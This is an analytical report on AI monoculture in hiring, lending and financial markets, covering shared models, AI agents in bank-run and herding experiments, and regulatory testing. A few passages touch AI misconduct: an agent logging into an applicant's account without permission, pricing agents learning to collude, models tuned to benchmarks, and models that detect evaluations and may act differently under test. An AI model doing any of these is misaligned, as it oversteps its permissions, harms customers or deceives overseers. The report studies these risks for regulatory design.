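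The proof compares the candidates each firm would hire under the best set of choices with those that earlier firms have already hired by its turn in the actual market. If earlier firms have taken at least half the value of those best-case hires, that value still counts toward the market's total. If they have taken less than half, more than half is still available, and firms could get it by switching to the rankings they would use under the best set of choices. Since no firm wants to switch, together they must already be getting at least as much as switching would give them.

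A limit of a factor of two is not very reassuring, because firms could still lose half the possible value. But the worst case that Kleinberg and colleagues construct is artificial. One candidate is worth 1, another is worth nearly 1, and a great many are worth nothing. The firms can choose between two shared rankings. One always puts the best candidate first and shuffles the rest. The other always puts both good candidates near the top, but in no particular order. Every firm picks the ranking that identifies the best candidate, so one firm hires that candidate and the others almost certainly hire someone worth nothing. The firms would do nearly twice as well if they all used the other ranking. The loss comes from sharing the wrong model, and requiring private models wouldn't address it.

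The limit also holds only if a ranking is at least as likely to put any two candidates in the right order as in the wrong one. A model strongly biased against some group breaks this condition. If the right order is only half as likely as the wrong one for some pairs, the limit rises from two to five. Without any such condition, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms.

The limit also doesn't cover candidates with negative value. Kleinberg and Raghavan had already noted that if a bad hire can cost more than he produces, firms' free choices can turn an overall gain into a loss, and a ratio can't describe that damage. This matters for lending, because a loan to the wrong borrower is worth less than no loan.

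Competition can also push firms towards different models when they earn less for output that resembles a competitor's. Raghavan (2024) studied such markets in *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, and had language models play Scattergories, a word game in which an answer scores only if nobody else gives it. Stronger competition led to more variety, and the best model depended on how strong the competition was. But the producers in his theoretical model still chose less variety than was best for everyone together. The incentive to differ also seems weaker in credit, where two lenders can profit from identical judgments as long as they have different customers.

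### Combining the models

A shared model can use information from more than one firm. Hedden and Raghavan point out that an ensemble could give each applicant the highest score from any of the separate models, and so reproduce the good result that Peng and Garg found for many firms. Averaging the scores could do even better, because taking only the highest score discards most of the information. In the long-tailed example above, the ensemble could use each applicant's middle score and ignore the absurd ones.

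They tested this in a simulation with 1,000 candidates, whose true values followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Every evaluation had a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. In one version, firms took turns to hire one person each. In the other, each firm had ten jobs and candidates could choose among their offers. Hedden and Raghavan ran each version 1,000 times for various numbers of firms and compared three arrangements:

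- In the ordinary monoculture, all firms used one estimate of each candidate.
- In the polyculture, every firm had its own independent estimate.
- In the ensemble, all firms used the average of the estimates from the polyculture.

The ensemble always hired the best people, with the polyculture close behind and the ordinary monoculture somewhat further back. The ordinary monoculture lagged partly because it had less information, since its firms shared one estimate while the other two setups had one for every firm. The simulation is therefore stronger evidence for gathering many independent estimates than for keeping them separate.

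Getting those estimates may be the hard part. One firm might give candidates a personality test while another looks at their social media, and each source may add so little to the other that no supplier would pay for both. If the separate evaluators are human managers, an ensemble would need all of their opinions on every candidate, which defeats the purpose of automating the decision. Firms that all rely on the ensemble also have less reason to maintain their own models. The firms would still be sharing one model, so a fault in the software that combines the scores would affect every firm at once.

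### Options that nobody tries

The objection that Hedden and Raghavan find "perhaps the most compelling" is about what firms learn over time. If a model always recommends what looks best now, firms may never find out that it has misjudged something. For example, if the first few recruiters happen to scroll past a good candidate, a hiring platform may rate her lower and stop showing her.

They study this with a standard problem called a multi-armed bandit. People arrive one at a time and choose between two options, each with an unknown probability of success. Everyone knows the results of the same few initial trials. Each person picks the option with the better record so far, without experimenting for the benefit of those who come later. With shared information, everyone sees all previous results, while with separate information, people see only the results from their own group.

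An unlucky start can make people abandon the better option for good, because its record can't recover if nobody tries it again. Suppose that, given the initial trials, any one group has a 20% chance of getting stuck this way. If everyone shares information, there is in effect only one group, so the chance that nobody discovers the better option is 20%. With five separate groups, all five would have to get stuck, and the chance of that is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. Hedden and Raghavan proved that, over a long enough time, people identify the better option more often when information is kept separate, whatever the two success rates are. In their simulations of 1,000 choices, more groups meant fewer failures.

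Success here means that someone who could see every group's results would identify the better option. A group stuck with the worse option doesn't benefit unless somebody tells it which option is better. If firms keep both their models and their results private, they may produce that knowledge without using it.

Hiring forces some exploration, because firms can't all hire the same favorite candidate. Hedden and Raghavan therefore ran a version with 100 candidates and 200 rounds of hiring, in which all firms saw how everyone they had hired performed. Firms with separate initial information still made better hires over time than firms with shared information, and they learned more about who the best candidates were. Firms using an ensemble that pooled all the initial information made much better hires than either group, and learned about as much as the firms with separate information.

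They also give reasons to expect less trouble in practice. Companies such as Google, Netflix and LinkedIn deliberately show users some results that don't look best, to learn more about those results. A few people who ignore the recommendations or have unusual tastes can also supply enough information for everyone else. A shared model could even raise the scores of candidates whose quality is uncertain. In a study by Danielle Li and co-authors that used hiring data from a Fortune 500 company, an algorithm of this kind selected a more demographically diverse group than algorithms that ranked candidates only by estimated quality.

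Hedden and Raghavan expect lenders to try borrowers whose risk is uncertain, since they can't all lend to the same few people. But a lender can instead lend more to borrowers it already knows, or lend less. If all ten lenders share a model that wrongly treats seasonal restaurants as bad risks, none of them will see the repayments that would prove it wrong. With ten different models, one lender might approve a few of these restaurants and discover the mistake. The other nine would learn of it only if they could see the repayment records, for example through a credit bureau.

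## What happens when similar AI agents act on one another?

Similar AI agents easily settle on the same action but struggle to choose different actions when they need to. In a financial panic, they might all hold their assets or all sell. Experiments only partly support the concern that AI agents will herd. Copies of one language model made different choices in a simulated panic, and language models followed the crowd less often than professional traders did.

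A lender can judge a borrower correctly whatever the other nine lenders decide. But an investor deciding whether to leave a fund has to consider what the other investors will do, just as they have to consider what she will do, because withdrawals by others may ruin the fund.

### To run or to stay

*Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024) uses game theory to study such choices. When a shock hits, each institution can either run, by selling assets and calling in loans, or stay. In the following example, with invented payoffs, two funds own the same bond.

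| | Fund B stays | Fund B runs |
|---|---|---|
| Fund A stays | Both gain 2 | A loses 6, B breaks even |
| Fund A runs | A breaks even, B loses 6 | Both lose 2 |

If both funds stay or both run, neither gains by switching alone. Either outcome can therefore last, and which one happens depends on what each fund expects the other to do. Fund A should run if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that Fund B will.

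Speed lowers that threshold, so fast agents could make a run easier to start as well as quicker. Daníelsson (2025), in *AI and financial stability*, argues that the first to sell gets the best price and the last may go bankrupt, so AI could shorten a crisis from days or weeks to minutes or hours. Suppose B's agent finishes selling before anyone at A notices, and A then loses 12 instead of 6. A should now run if it sees more than a one-in-six chance that B will.

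Suppose each fund's agent runs after 20% of shocks. If the agents decide independently, both run after 4% of shocks, and exactly one runs after 32%. If they are copies that always decide alike, both run after 20%, but neither is ever left holding the bond while the other sells. With the original payoffs, the two funds' combined gain averages 0.48 per shock with independent agents and 2.4 with copies. The funds therefore have good reason to share a model, even though sharing makes a joint run five times as likely. If only joint runs hurt anyone else, sharing a model makes society worse off overall once each joint run costs outsiders more than 12.

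Agents can act together without communicating. Danielsson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describes how one agent's sales move prices, which other agents treat as information and respond to by selling too. If the agents keep learning, they also train one another in this way. He says they could absorb a shock or amplify it, but thinks a monoculture makes a crisis more likely because the same few models interpret the same signals in the same way. That explains why the agents would make the same choice, but his point about objectives better explains why they would choose to run. Financial institutions pursue profit on perhaps 999 days out of 1,000 and survival on the remaining day, when an agent that puts survival first will lean towards running.

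People could also lose confidence in the model itself. In a policy note based on a report for the European Systemic Risk Board, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues point out that people are quick to abandon an algorithm once they see it make a mistake. If many firms discover the same flaw at once, they may all rush to undo the positions they took based on the model.

A central bank may be able to rule out the bad outcome. Daníelsson suggests lending facilities that start automatically under rules announced in advance. If such a facility capped the loss at 1 for a fund that stays, staying would be the better choice whatever the other fund did. He warns that firms could exploit a badly designed facility.

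### Copies that don't agree

The example assumed that copies of an agent always decide alike. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, tested this in a simulated investment fund. The fund has 50 investors, and 30 of them can either redeem their shares now for 1 each or stay. To pay out 1, the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25, so each withdrawal hurts those who remain. An investor who stays gets:

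(50 − 1.25 × W) ÷ (50 − W) × 2 × θ

W is the number of others who redeem, and θ measures the strength of the economy from 0 to 1. When θ is 0.6, staying pays 1.2 if nobody else redeems and 0.79 if all 29 others do, and it is the better choice as long as fewer than 20 others redeem. Redeeming is always better when θ is below 0.5, and staying is always better when θ is a little over 0.75 or higher. Between those values, the best choice depends on how many others redeem.

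The researchers gave the same prompt to 30 copies of R1, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with its randomness setting at zero. All the copies chose correctly where one choice was always better. In the middle range, where neither choice was always better, they split. According to their written reasoning, some stayed because they expected the others to choose what was best for everyone. Others redeemed because they assumed the worst, or assumed the others were equally likely to stay or redeem. The researchers think tiny numerical differences between runs led the copies to reason differently. Firms that share a model therefore won't necessarily make the same decision, even with the same information.

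The copies became more orderly when each received its own slightly inaccurate estimate of θ. Their reasoning converged on one rule, which was to redeem if the estimate was below a cut-off, as theory predicts. When investors all have exactly the same information, they may all run or all stay, depending on what they expect of one another. Small differences in their private information leave only one stable cut-off, at a θ of about 0.57 here. Runs between 0.5 and that cut-off are still needless, because everyone would be better off staying, but they become predictable. If financial firms all buy their data from the same few vendors, they may lose some of the differences that make runs predictable.

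Q-learning agents, a simpler kind that starts with no knowledge of the game and learns by trial and error which choice pays better, moved together much more reliably. Thirty of them all switched from redeeming to staying at the same θ, about 0.56. In a second version of the game, the fund returned 2 with probability θ and nothing otherwise, before the cost of withdrawals, so the average return was unchanged. The language models behaved much as before, but the Q-learning agents began to redeem even when the economy was strong and staying was better whatever the others did.

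The way the agents learn explains why. After each round, an agent's new estimate of what a choice is worth is 90% of its old estimate plus 10% of the latest payoff. At a θ of 0.8, staying is worth 1.6 on average if everyone stays. An agent that has learned this will lower its estimate to about 0.94 after five defaults in a row, which is less than the certain 1 from redeeming. The chance that any given five rounds all end in default is only about 1 in 3,000, but the agents played 500,000 rounds. Once an agent prefers to redeem, it stays only in occasional random experiments, which become rarer over time, so it may never correct its estimate. Each redemption also makes staying less attractive for the other agents. All 30 agents had the same weakness, which pushed them all towards redeeming.

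### Naming the same city, or a different one

In the middle range of the fund game, a model can find good arguments for either choice. Many situations have a more obvious answer, and there copies of a model agree much more often. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, measured this with 16 language models and 301 people in the United States. They asked 12 open questions, such as to name a city, a colour or a positive number, under three sets of instructions. Some participants simply had to give a valid answer. Others earned a reward only if their answer matched that of another participant they couldn't communicate with, and the rest earned one only if the two answers differed. (The people could win a dollar, while the models were just told about a reward.)

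The table shows how often two participants gave the same answer.

| | Two people | Two copies of one model | Any two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reason to match or differ | 14% | 58% | 36% |
| Reward for matching | 31% | 72% | 52% |
| Reward for differing | 4% | 27% | 8% |

Ballestero and colleagues call the similarity in the first row primary monoculture. These agents are alike from the start, perhaps because they learned from similar data. Strategic monoculture is the change in similarity when agents have a reason to match or differ. For example, the share of models' answers to the number question that were "1" was 5.8% without a reward for matching and 78.8% with one. The models' written reasoning is consistent with this. They looked for obvious answers when they needed to match and obscure ones when they needed to differ.

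The estimate of primary monoculture depends on the wording of the instructions. Only models offered a reward were told to think thoroughly. When the researchers added that instruction to the first task, which offered no reward, agreement between copies fell from 57% to 45% among the 14 models still available. Some of the similarity therefore came from quick answers, and the incentive to match made more difference than the table shows. Three of the 16 models agreed with their copies less often when they were trying to match.

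People were much better than the models at giving different answers from each other. In theory, differing is easier than matching, since two players who each pick one of the 26 letters at random will differ 96% of the time. But two copies of a model that both look for an obscure answer may find the same one. Google's Gemma3-27B was the extreme case, matching its copies 93% of the time even when rewarded for differing.

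The models knew enough answers to differ. When the researchers had each model list up to 100 answers and pick one at random, copies agreed only 12% of the time. Turning up the models' randomness setting also helped them differ but made them worse at matching. Telling them they were playing an exact copy reduced agreement by only about two percentage points.

Regulators need to distinguish between matching and differing because markets need agents to do both. Two funds deciding whether to run gain by making the same choice, but funds that pick the same shares can cause each other losses, as the hedge funds did in August 2007. Employers can also gain from differing, as the previous section showed. In an example from Ballestero and colleagues, two employers' agents each study either applicants' CVs or their cover letters, which are equally informative. If the agents choose different documents,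 73% of each firm's hires are highly productive, compared with 69% if they choose the same one. But neither agent knows which document the other will pick.

Using different models cut agreement from 27% to 8% when agents were rewarded for differing. But agents running different models also raised their agreement from 36% to 52% when rewarded for matching. So if a regulator finds that two firms' agents give different answers in an ordinary test, it can't conclude that they will still differ when they have something to gain from acting alike.

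### Do AI traders follow the crowd?

An agent may also copy what others have done. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated a herding experiment with language models as traders in place of the original 32 finance professionals in London. They averaged the results of four models.

The traders act in turn and can buy or sell an asset that will turn out to be worth either 0 or 100. Each sees the earlier trades and has a private hint that is right 70% of the time. The price starts at 50. If the first trader buys, it rises to 70. A second trader whose hint points to 0 should then value the asset at 50 and sell. In this version the price already fully reflects earlier trades, so traders never gain by ignoring their own hints. The models planned to buy if the hint pointed to 100 and sell if it pointed to 0 in 61% of decisions,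 compared with 46% for the professionals. They traded the same way regardless of their hint in less than 10% of decisions, under a third of the professionals' rate.

In another version, following the crowd can be sensible. The price moves slowly because the price-setter doubts that the traders know anything, so after two purchases it is only about 58. But a trader who knows that the earlier buyers probably had hints should value the asset at about 69 and buy, even if his own hint is unfavorable. The models were reluctant to do this. Across the versions, they ignored their hints in 0% to 9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for the professionals, and when they ignored them, they tended to trade against the crowd. After the researchers told them when following the crowd would be profitable, they did so more often but were still reluctant.

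This is evidence against the idea that AI traders will stampede because they imitate one another. However, we can learn little from it about traders that are alike, because Hansen and Lee gave each trader its own hint. They also say that monoculture is not their focus. An agent that sticks to its own judgment protects the market only if its judgment differs from the other agents'. If ten funds' agents read the same news report and each follows its own reading, all ten may sell without copying one another.

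When the researchers used "red" for good hints and "green" for bad ones, the models made very few rational decisions, apparently because they associated green with good news. A human trader might make that mistake too, but if many funds used the same model, they could all make it at the same time.

Meng and Chen (2026), in *AI-Driven Alpha Decay*, argue that AI traders are becoming more alike. In their theory, investors who train similar models on similar data find the same opportunities and quickly use them up by trading on them. In a simulation they matched to patterns in real filings, the portfolios of large investors became 42% more similar between 2013 and 2024. Because this figure is simulated, it illustrates their theory but doesn't confirm it.

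### Can similar agents keep prices high?

Customers may suffer if pricing agents coordinate too well. Suppose two shops each earn 10 a week if both charge a high price and 6 if both charge a low one. If only one charges the low price, it takes most customers and earns 15, while the other earns 2. In any given week, each shop earns more by charging the low price, whatever the other does. Competition should therefore bring both down to 6, unless they expect undercutting to start a price war that later costs them more than they gained.

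Two copies that always made the same choice could never undercut each other. They would earn 10 each at the high price or 6 each at the low price, so an agent that took this into account would choose the high price. Real copies are less predictable, as the fund experiment showed, and two shops will usually have different costs and sales data.

Agents can learn to keep prices high without any agreement between their owners. Anand and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Calvano and co-authors in which Q-learning agents reliably learned to do this, and a 2024 study by Fish and co-authors that found the same with language models. Hansen and Lee mention similar results for simulated trading agents. But learning agents don't always find the most profitable outcome. In the fund experiment with default risk, Q-learning agents coordinated on a choice that made them all poorer.

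Identical agents may collude more readily than different ones. In Ballestero and colleagues' experiment, copies of the same model matched 72% of the time when matching was rewarded, compared with 52% for pairs of different models. This evidence is indirect, because neither player in that game could gain by betraying the other, whereas a shop can gain by undercutting a competitor. Matching also isn't necessarily collusion, since two shops can match on a low price. A better test would have agents compete over many rounds with the same costs and instructions, and vary only whether they use the same model. My guess that identical agents collude more readily would be of little use to a court, but given the 52% rate, a firm probably can't rule out collusion just because its competitor uses a different supplier.

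Competition authorities are already interested in how firms use such tools. In May 2026, Daniel Glad, a US antitrust official, said that a company can't call its AI governance mature if nobody asks whether its tools help it coordinate with competitors.

### From experiments to markets

These experiments are better evidence of what can happen than of how often it will. They used language models from 2025 or earlier, which had short instructions, a simple choice to make and nothing of their own at stake. A real trading agent would have its firm's data, positions and risk limits, and often a person who must approve its trades. In this year's survey, few asset managers had given AI much authority over trades.

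Some of these differences should make real agents less alike. In the fund experiment, a little private information was enough to change how copies of a model behaved, and firms have a great deal of it. Others could make things worse. Real agents can watch prices continuously and react to each other's trades within seconds, while the language models in the experiment decided only once. Banks may also give their agents strict instructions to protect the bank in a crisis, which would push many agents in the same direction even if they used different models.

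Evidence from real markets is starting to appear. Ballestero and colleagues cite a 2026 working paper by Cao, Wang and Yang, which found that access to generative AI was leading to monoculture in the cryptocurrency market. Danielsson's examples of technology speeding up a crisis are mostly older, such as the October 1987 crash, to which automated selling contributed.

A market fall would be hard to trace to similar AI agents. If 20 funds sell within a minute, their agents may share a model, may have copied each other, or may all have had a good reason to sell. The trades look the same in each case. An investigator would need the agents' logs and inputs, and could then run the same inputs through a different model. If that model also sold, the shared model probably wasn't the main cause.

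## Which parts of AI regulation should be the same for everyone?

Regulators have good reason to test every firm's AI decision models on the same cases, record outcomes the same way and hold every firm to the same minimum standards. They have much less reason to make firms use the same model. The experience of bank regulators supports this, although some of their tools are harder to apply to AI than to bank capital.

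### How far the comparison with banks holds

Banks used internal models to measure their risk for regulators, and a lower estimate let a bank hold less capital. By contrast, a lender has its own reason to fix a bad AI model for loan decisions, because the model loses it money. A firm's assessment of its own AI system is more like a bank's internal model. If lenders must add human review to any system they class as high-risk, each lender gains by classing its system as low-risk, regardless of how good its loans are.

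The evidence that banks understated risk is therefore more a reason to distrust self-assessments than to distrust lenders' own models. But a lender's interests don't protect everyone its model affects. A lender that wrongly refuses a sound business loses the profit on one loan, while the owner may lose the business.

Banks also built their internal models, while most firms that use a leading AI model rent it from one of a few suppliers. A supervisor who finds a fault in a bank's own model can order the bank to correct it, but a lender can't retrain its supplier's model. In its June 2026 consultation, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the Financial Stability Board noted that banks often know little about the training data and design of the AI they buy, though they remain accountable for what it does. It also warned that a new version of a model may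 perform worse, and that going back to the old one can be difficult or impossible. A supervisor's approval of a rented model could be out of date within weeks. But one inspection of a supplier's model would cover every lender that rents it.

A capital ratio is a single number, and defaults eventually provide some check on the estimates behind it. Many AI decisions have no such check. For example, if every lender refuses an applicant, no one learns whether the applicant would have repaid. If a language model summarizes an applicant's accounts, several different summaries may be acceptable. Agents are even harder to judge, because the FSB wants firms to consider whether an agent's steps were appropriate as well as whether it reached its goal. An agent could reach its goal inappropriately, for example by logging into an applicant's account without permission to get a missing tax return.

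Capital also absorbs losses from errors that nobody foresaw. A lender can set money aside to compensate people its model has harmed, but compensation won't always undo the harm, so AI rules have to rely more on preventing errors.

### Four Basel tools applied to AI lending

Four of the tools that bank regulators use have fairly direct counterparts for AI credit models.

| Basel tool | Counterpart | What it would require |
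|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical portfolios | Common test cases | Every lender runs the same applications through its model and reports the result for each one |
| Backtesting | Tracking of outcomes | Every lender records its predictions and what happened to the loans, in the same format |
| Model approval | Outside validation | Someone independent of the lender and its supplier examines the model, with access to both firms |
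| Output floor | A minimum set by the regulator | No lender's self-assessment can reduce its duties below that minimum |

Suppose one of the ten lenders rents a language model and fine-tunes it on its own loans. It receives 10,000 applications a year for loans of 20,000 each, approves 6,000 and refuses the 4,000 with an estimated PD above 8%. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

The regulator sends the lender 2,000 old applications that experts have already checked in full. The model refuses 800 of them, and the experts would have approved 120 of those, or 15%. The lender had reported an error rate of 5% from its own tests. Chance doesn't explain the gap, because it would rarely move a result based on 800 refusals by more than about 2.5 percentage points. The lender may have tested its model on easier cases, or the regulator's test may be at fault, for example if the experts saw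 bank statements that the model never received. The EBA's experience with currency forwards suggests ruling out a faulty test first.

An outside validator could look for the cause. If the model is misreading the accounts of seasonal businesses, for example, the validator has to find out whether the fault lies in the supplier's model or in the lender's fine-tuning. Suppose it costs 1 million to examine the supplier's model and 100,000 to examine one lender's version of it. Ten lenders renting the model would spend 11 million if each paid for both examinations, but 2 million if they shared the examination of the supplier's model. The FSB's consultation mentions pooled audits as an option. But if the shared validator misses a fault in the supplier's model, all ten lenders keep it.

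Tracking outcomes is straightforward for the 6,000 loans that the lender makes. If their average PD is 2%, it should expect about 120 defaults. Suppose there are 168. If defaults were independent, chance would typically move the total by only about 11, so the model looks much too optimistic. But a recession could also have caused the extra defaults. The regulator can check whether other lenders also had more defaults than predicted. If they did, and they all use the same model, the cause could be either the economy or the model. If some of them use different models and predicted their defaults correctly, the economy is a less likely explanation. A common record of outcomes is therefore more informative when lenders use different models. The FSB similarly considers benchmarking most helpful when the other model uses different data or methods.

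The record contains nothing about the 4,000 refused applicants. To learn about them, the lender could approve 200 at random. If the model's average PD for them is 15%, the lender should expect 30 defaults and, with an LGD of 45%, a loss of 270,000 before interest. If only 12 default, the model has overestimated their risk. The sample would still be too small to learn much about rare groups. If one refused applicant in 50 runs a seasonal restaurant, it would include about four of them. Ten lenders could pool such samples to get about 40, but only if they record the same things in the same way. The experiment could also harm applicants, since a loan that someone can't repay may leave her worse off than a refusal.

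Finally, suppose the law requires staff to re-examine a random sample of refusals, twice as large as the number the lender expects to be wrong. The lender estimates that 5% of its 4,000 refusals, or 200, are wrong, so it would have to re-examine 400. The regulator's test implies that 600 are wrong, which would require 1,200 re-examinations. A floor set at 72.5% of the regulator's figure, the percentage used in Basel, would require at least 870. If the regulator's estimate is right, 870 re-examinations would reverse about 130 refusals, compared with about 60 for 400 re-examinations.

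The lender gains nothing by lowering its own estimate from 5% to 2%, because it would still have to re-examine 870 refusals. This works only if the regulator calculates the floor from its own test, as with Basel's earlier floor for complex credit trades, rather than from the lenders' estimates.

### What current rules standardize

Existing AI rules standardize processes more than results. Under the EU's AI Act, AI that evaluates the creditworthiness of natural persons is high-risk, as the trade association Leaseurope notes. The Act's credit rules would therefore apply to a loan to a self-employed baker but probably not to a loan to a company. The Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy but doesn't give a number. It leaves the details to harmonized standards, which are technical documents that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write at the EU's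 request. If a company follows such a standard, the law presumes that it meets the requirements the standard covers.

The EU will have a common standard for credit scoring, but the Act lets the company that supplies the system check its own compliance, without an outside body. Authorities can investigate later, and the record of banks' internal models suggests that they should check the companies' results closely.

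The standards are also late. Smith, who writes a newsletter on AI standards, says this is partly because an unusually large committee has to reach consensus and partly because some of the requested standards cover areas with no state of the art to draw on. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (October 2025) announced exceptional measures to speed up the work.

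The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them, partly so that companies would have the standards first. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for standalone systems, which include most credit-scoring software, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. The European Commission had proposed starting the rules some time after the standards were ready, and by December 2027 at the latest for standalone systems. The final dates are fixed, so if the standards are delayed again, companies may have to comply before they are finished.

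In April 2026 the three US federal banking agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk with a looser version, described in *Model Risk Management* (2026) by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). The new guidance covers model testing, validation, comparison of predictions with outcomes, and models bought from vendors. The agencies expect it to matter most for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they won't criticize a bank for failing to follow it.

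The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving". It still applies to other kinds of AI, as the consultancy Patomak points out in *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. It therefore covers a conventional machine-learning model that scores a bank's applicants, but not a language-model agent that assesses the same applicants. Sullivan & Cromwell notes that banks' general duties to manage risk still apply to the agent, but those duties don't give an examiner much basis for comparing one bank's agent with another's.

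In September, the umbrella group for state bank regulators, which supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners can use (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). Later that month, a bipartisan coalition of 26 attorneys general asked Congress to regulate AI. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework* (2026) lists their demands, which include federal oversight of safety testing, backed by "consistent performance benchmarks", and no federal override of state AI laws. The attorneys general want the same tests everywhere, with each state still free to add its own rules.

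Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, contrasted this with the banking agencies' decision to leave agentic AI out of their guidance. The contrast is fair, but it comes from the newspaper. The coalition's announcement is about AI development in general and doesn't mention the bank guidance.

The gap has since narrowed. On 4 November, OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced a framework for examiners who evaluate banks' use of what it calls super intelligence. The framework (OCC, 2026) covers agentic systems and uses such as credit decisions, payments and market activities. It has sections on testing, performance monitoring, vendors and independent challenge, along with illustrative risk tiers. Examiners at national banks now have a common set of topics to raise about AI agents, but they still lack a common test.

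The FSB's practices leave firms even more freedom. Its June consultation proposed 12 and described them as a menu rather than an international standard. One practice is to test AI systems and monitor their performance. The FSB prefers firms to decide what counts as acceptable performance before they see the results, which makes it harder to excuse bad ones. In one of its case studies, a large bank found that a new machine-learning model for its trading business didn't consistently beat the older model and had been trained on unrepresentative data, so it postponed the new model. But each firm sets its own thresholds, so two lenders could both follow the FSB's practices even if one accepted an error rate of 5% and the other 15%.

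The final version, published in October, is also voluntary, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026). It is stricter on agents, and firms should set clear triggers for when an agent must ask for human approval, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). GFMA, a trade association for large financial firms, asked in its consultation response (2026) that nobody turn the practices or case studies into prescriptive rules. That request is reasonable for practices that depend on a firm's size and business, but less convincing for test cases, since two lenders judging the same kind of borrower can answer the same questions whatever their size.

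### Training to the test

In the lending example, the floor means that the lender no longer benefits from overrating its own model, but it does benefit from doing well on the regulator's test. If it cuts its error rate on the test from 15% to 10%, its minimum falls from 870 re-examinations to 580. It can lower that error rate by building a better model or by tuning the model to the kind of cases in the test.

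AI developers have long had similar incentives, with mixed results. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote more than 1,000 new school arithmetic problems to match a popular public benchmark. Some language models scored up to about 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, and models that were better at reproducing the old problems tended to have larger drops. But many leading models did about as well on both sets.

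In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a well-known image recognition benchmark, from scratch. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models that had done better on the old test still tended to do better on the new one. The researchers thought the new images were slightly harder, and they found little evidence that years of work on the old test had made the rankings unreliable. This is less reassuring for a regulator than for a researcher, who mostly wants to know which model is better. A minimum standard depends on the score itself, so a small change in how the regulator collects its test cases could decide whether a lender passes.

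Firms can also inflate a score without changing how they build models. In 2025 Shivalika Singh and colleagues reported that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models on a popular leaderboard before releasing Llama 4. If 27 versions are equally good and each score has a typical random error of 1 point, the best score will be about 2 points too high on average. A regulator should therefore limit the number of attempts or count all of them.

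### Do common tests make models alike?

A common test might make models more alike even if nobody cheats. Suppose 90% of applicants resemble the cases in the regulator's test, and the other 10% run seasonal businesses, which the test leaves out. At first, each lender's model misjudges 10% of each group, and the models' errors are independent. The suppliers then tune their models to the test. Each model's error rate for ordinary applicants falls to 4%, and those errors remain independent. But all the models learn to treat steady income as a sign of safety, so they all misjudge the same 20% of seasonal businesses.

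| | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate on the regulator's test | 10% | 4% |
| Error rate among all applicants | 10% | 5.6% |
| Applicants whom two given models both misjudge | 1% | 2.1% |
| Applicants whom all ten models misjudge | 1 in 10 billion | 2% |

Each model is now better overall, and the test shows a large improvement. But two lenders misjudge the same applicant twice as often, and one applicant in 50 can't get a loan from either.

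Nobody seems to have tested directly whether common benchmarks have this effect. Two findings are consistent with it. Horia Mania and colleagues found in 2019 that models built for ImageNet agreed with one another much more than their accuracy would predict, and Goel and colleagues found that better language models are more alike. But the models in these studies also shared training data and methods, and some questions are harder than others, which could explain the similarity too. Mania and colleagues also proved that similarity between models makes it safer to reuse a test, because similar models have fewer different ways to overfit it. A regulator's test could therefore still measure each model well while the models all fail on the same people.

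In the example, the test does harm because it leaves out seasonal businesses. If they made up 10% of the test cases, the tuned models would have a measured error rate of 5.6% instead of 4%, and a supplier would have a reason to fix the error. A broad test could thus harmlessly make models more alike by removing their separate mistakes. The regulator should worry about mistakes the test can't reveal, though it can't list those in advance.

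### Hidden tests and their costs

Hidden test cases seem to work in competitions on the data-science site Kaggle. Entrants see their scores on part of the test data, but they know that the rest, which stays hidden until the end, will decide who wins. Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues examined more than 100 of these competitions in 2019 and found little evidence that entrants had tuned their models too closely to the visible part.

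Keeping the test cases secret is harder when lenders rent their models. When a lender runs a test application through its supplier's model, the text usually passes through the supplier's servers, and the supplier could store it and train on it. The regulator could forbid this or use each set of cases only once. But new credit cases take time to produce, because it takes a year to find out whether a loan made today will default within a year. If lending conditions change quickly, even a new test will be somewhat out of date.

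A model may also behave differently when it detects a test, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars cut their emissions when their software detected a laboratory test. Joe Needham and colleagues reported in 2025 that leading language models could often distinguish an evaluation from ordinary use. Regulators could reduce this problem by mixing test applications with real ones, so that neither the lender nor its model can tell them apart. This would require invented applicants whose records look real to a credit bureau.

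Secrecy also makes a test less fair. American banks sued the Federal Reserve because its hidden stress-test models helped set their capital requirements, and a lender that fails a hidden AI test could make the same complaint. The regulator could publish the scoring method and the types of cases in advance, but keep the actual cases secret until it has replaced them. Once the old cases were released, a lender could check whether the regulator had scored it correctly, and outside researchers could look for groups the test had left out.

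The regulator can also check whether models are becoming more alike by comparing their answers from year to year. Suppose two models each get 10% of the hidden cases wrong in both years, but the share that both get wrong rises from 2% to 5%. If the rise comes mainly from kinds of cases that the regulator has never published, suppliers are probably not just learning the test, and a shared foundation model or shared data would be worth investigating.

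## Could a rule requiring different AI models work?

A rule requiring AI models to differ from one another, called a diversity mandate, could probably work inside a single firm, which chooses all its own models and can test them on the same cases. It would be much harder to apply to a whole market, because no firm controls what its competitors use, and different suppliers' models can make the same mistakes. None of the financial authorities discussed below seems to have adopted such a rule.

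Regulators could encourage diversity in stronger or milder ways. The table starts with the strongest.

| Instrument | Who must act | What the regulator must measure | How firms could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
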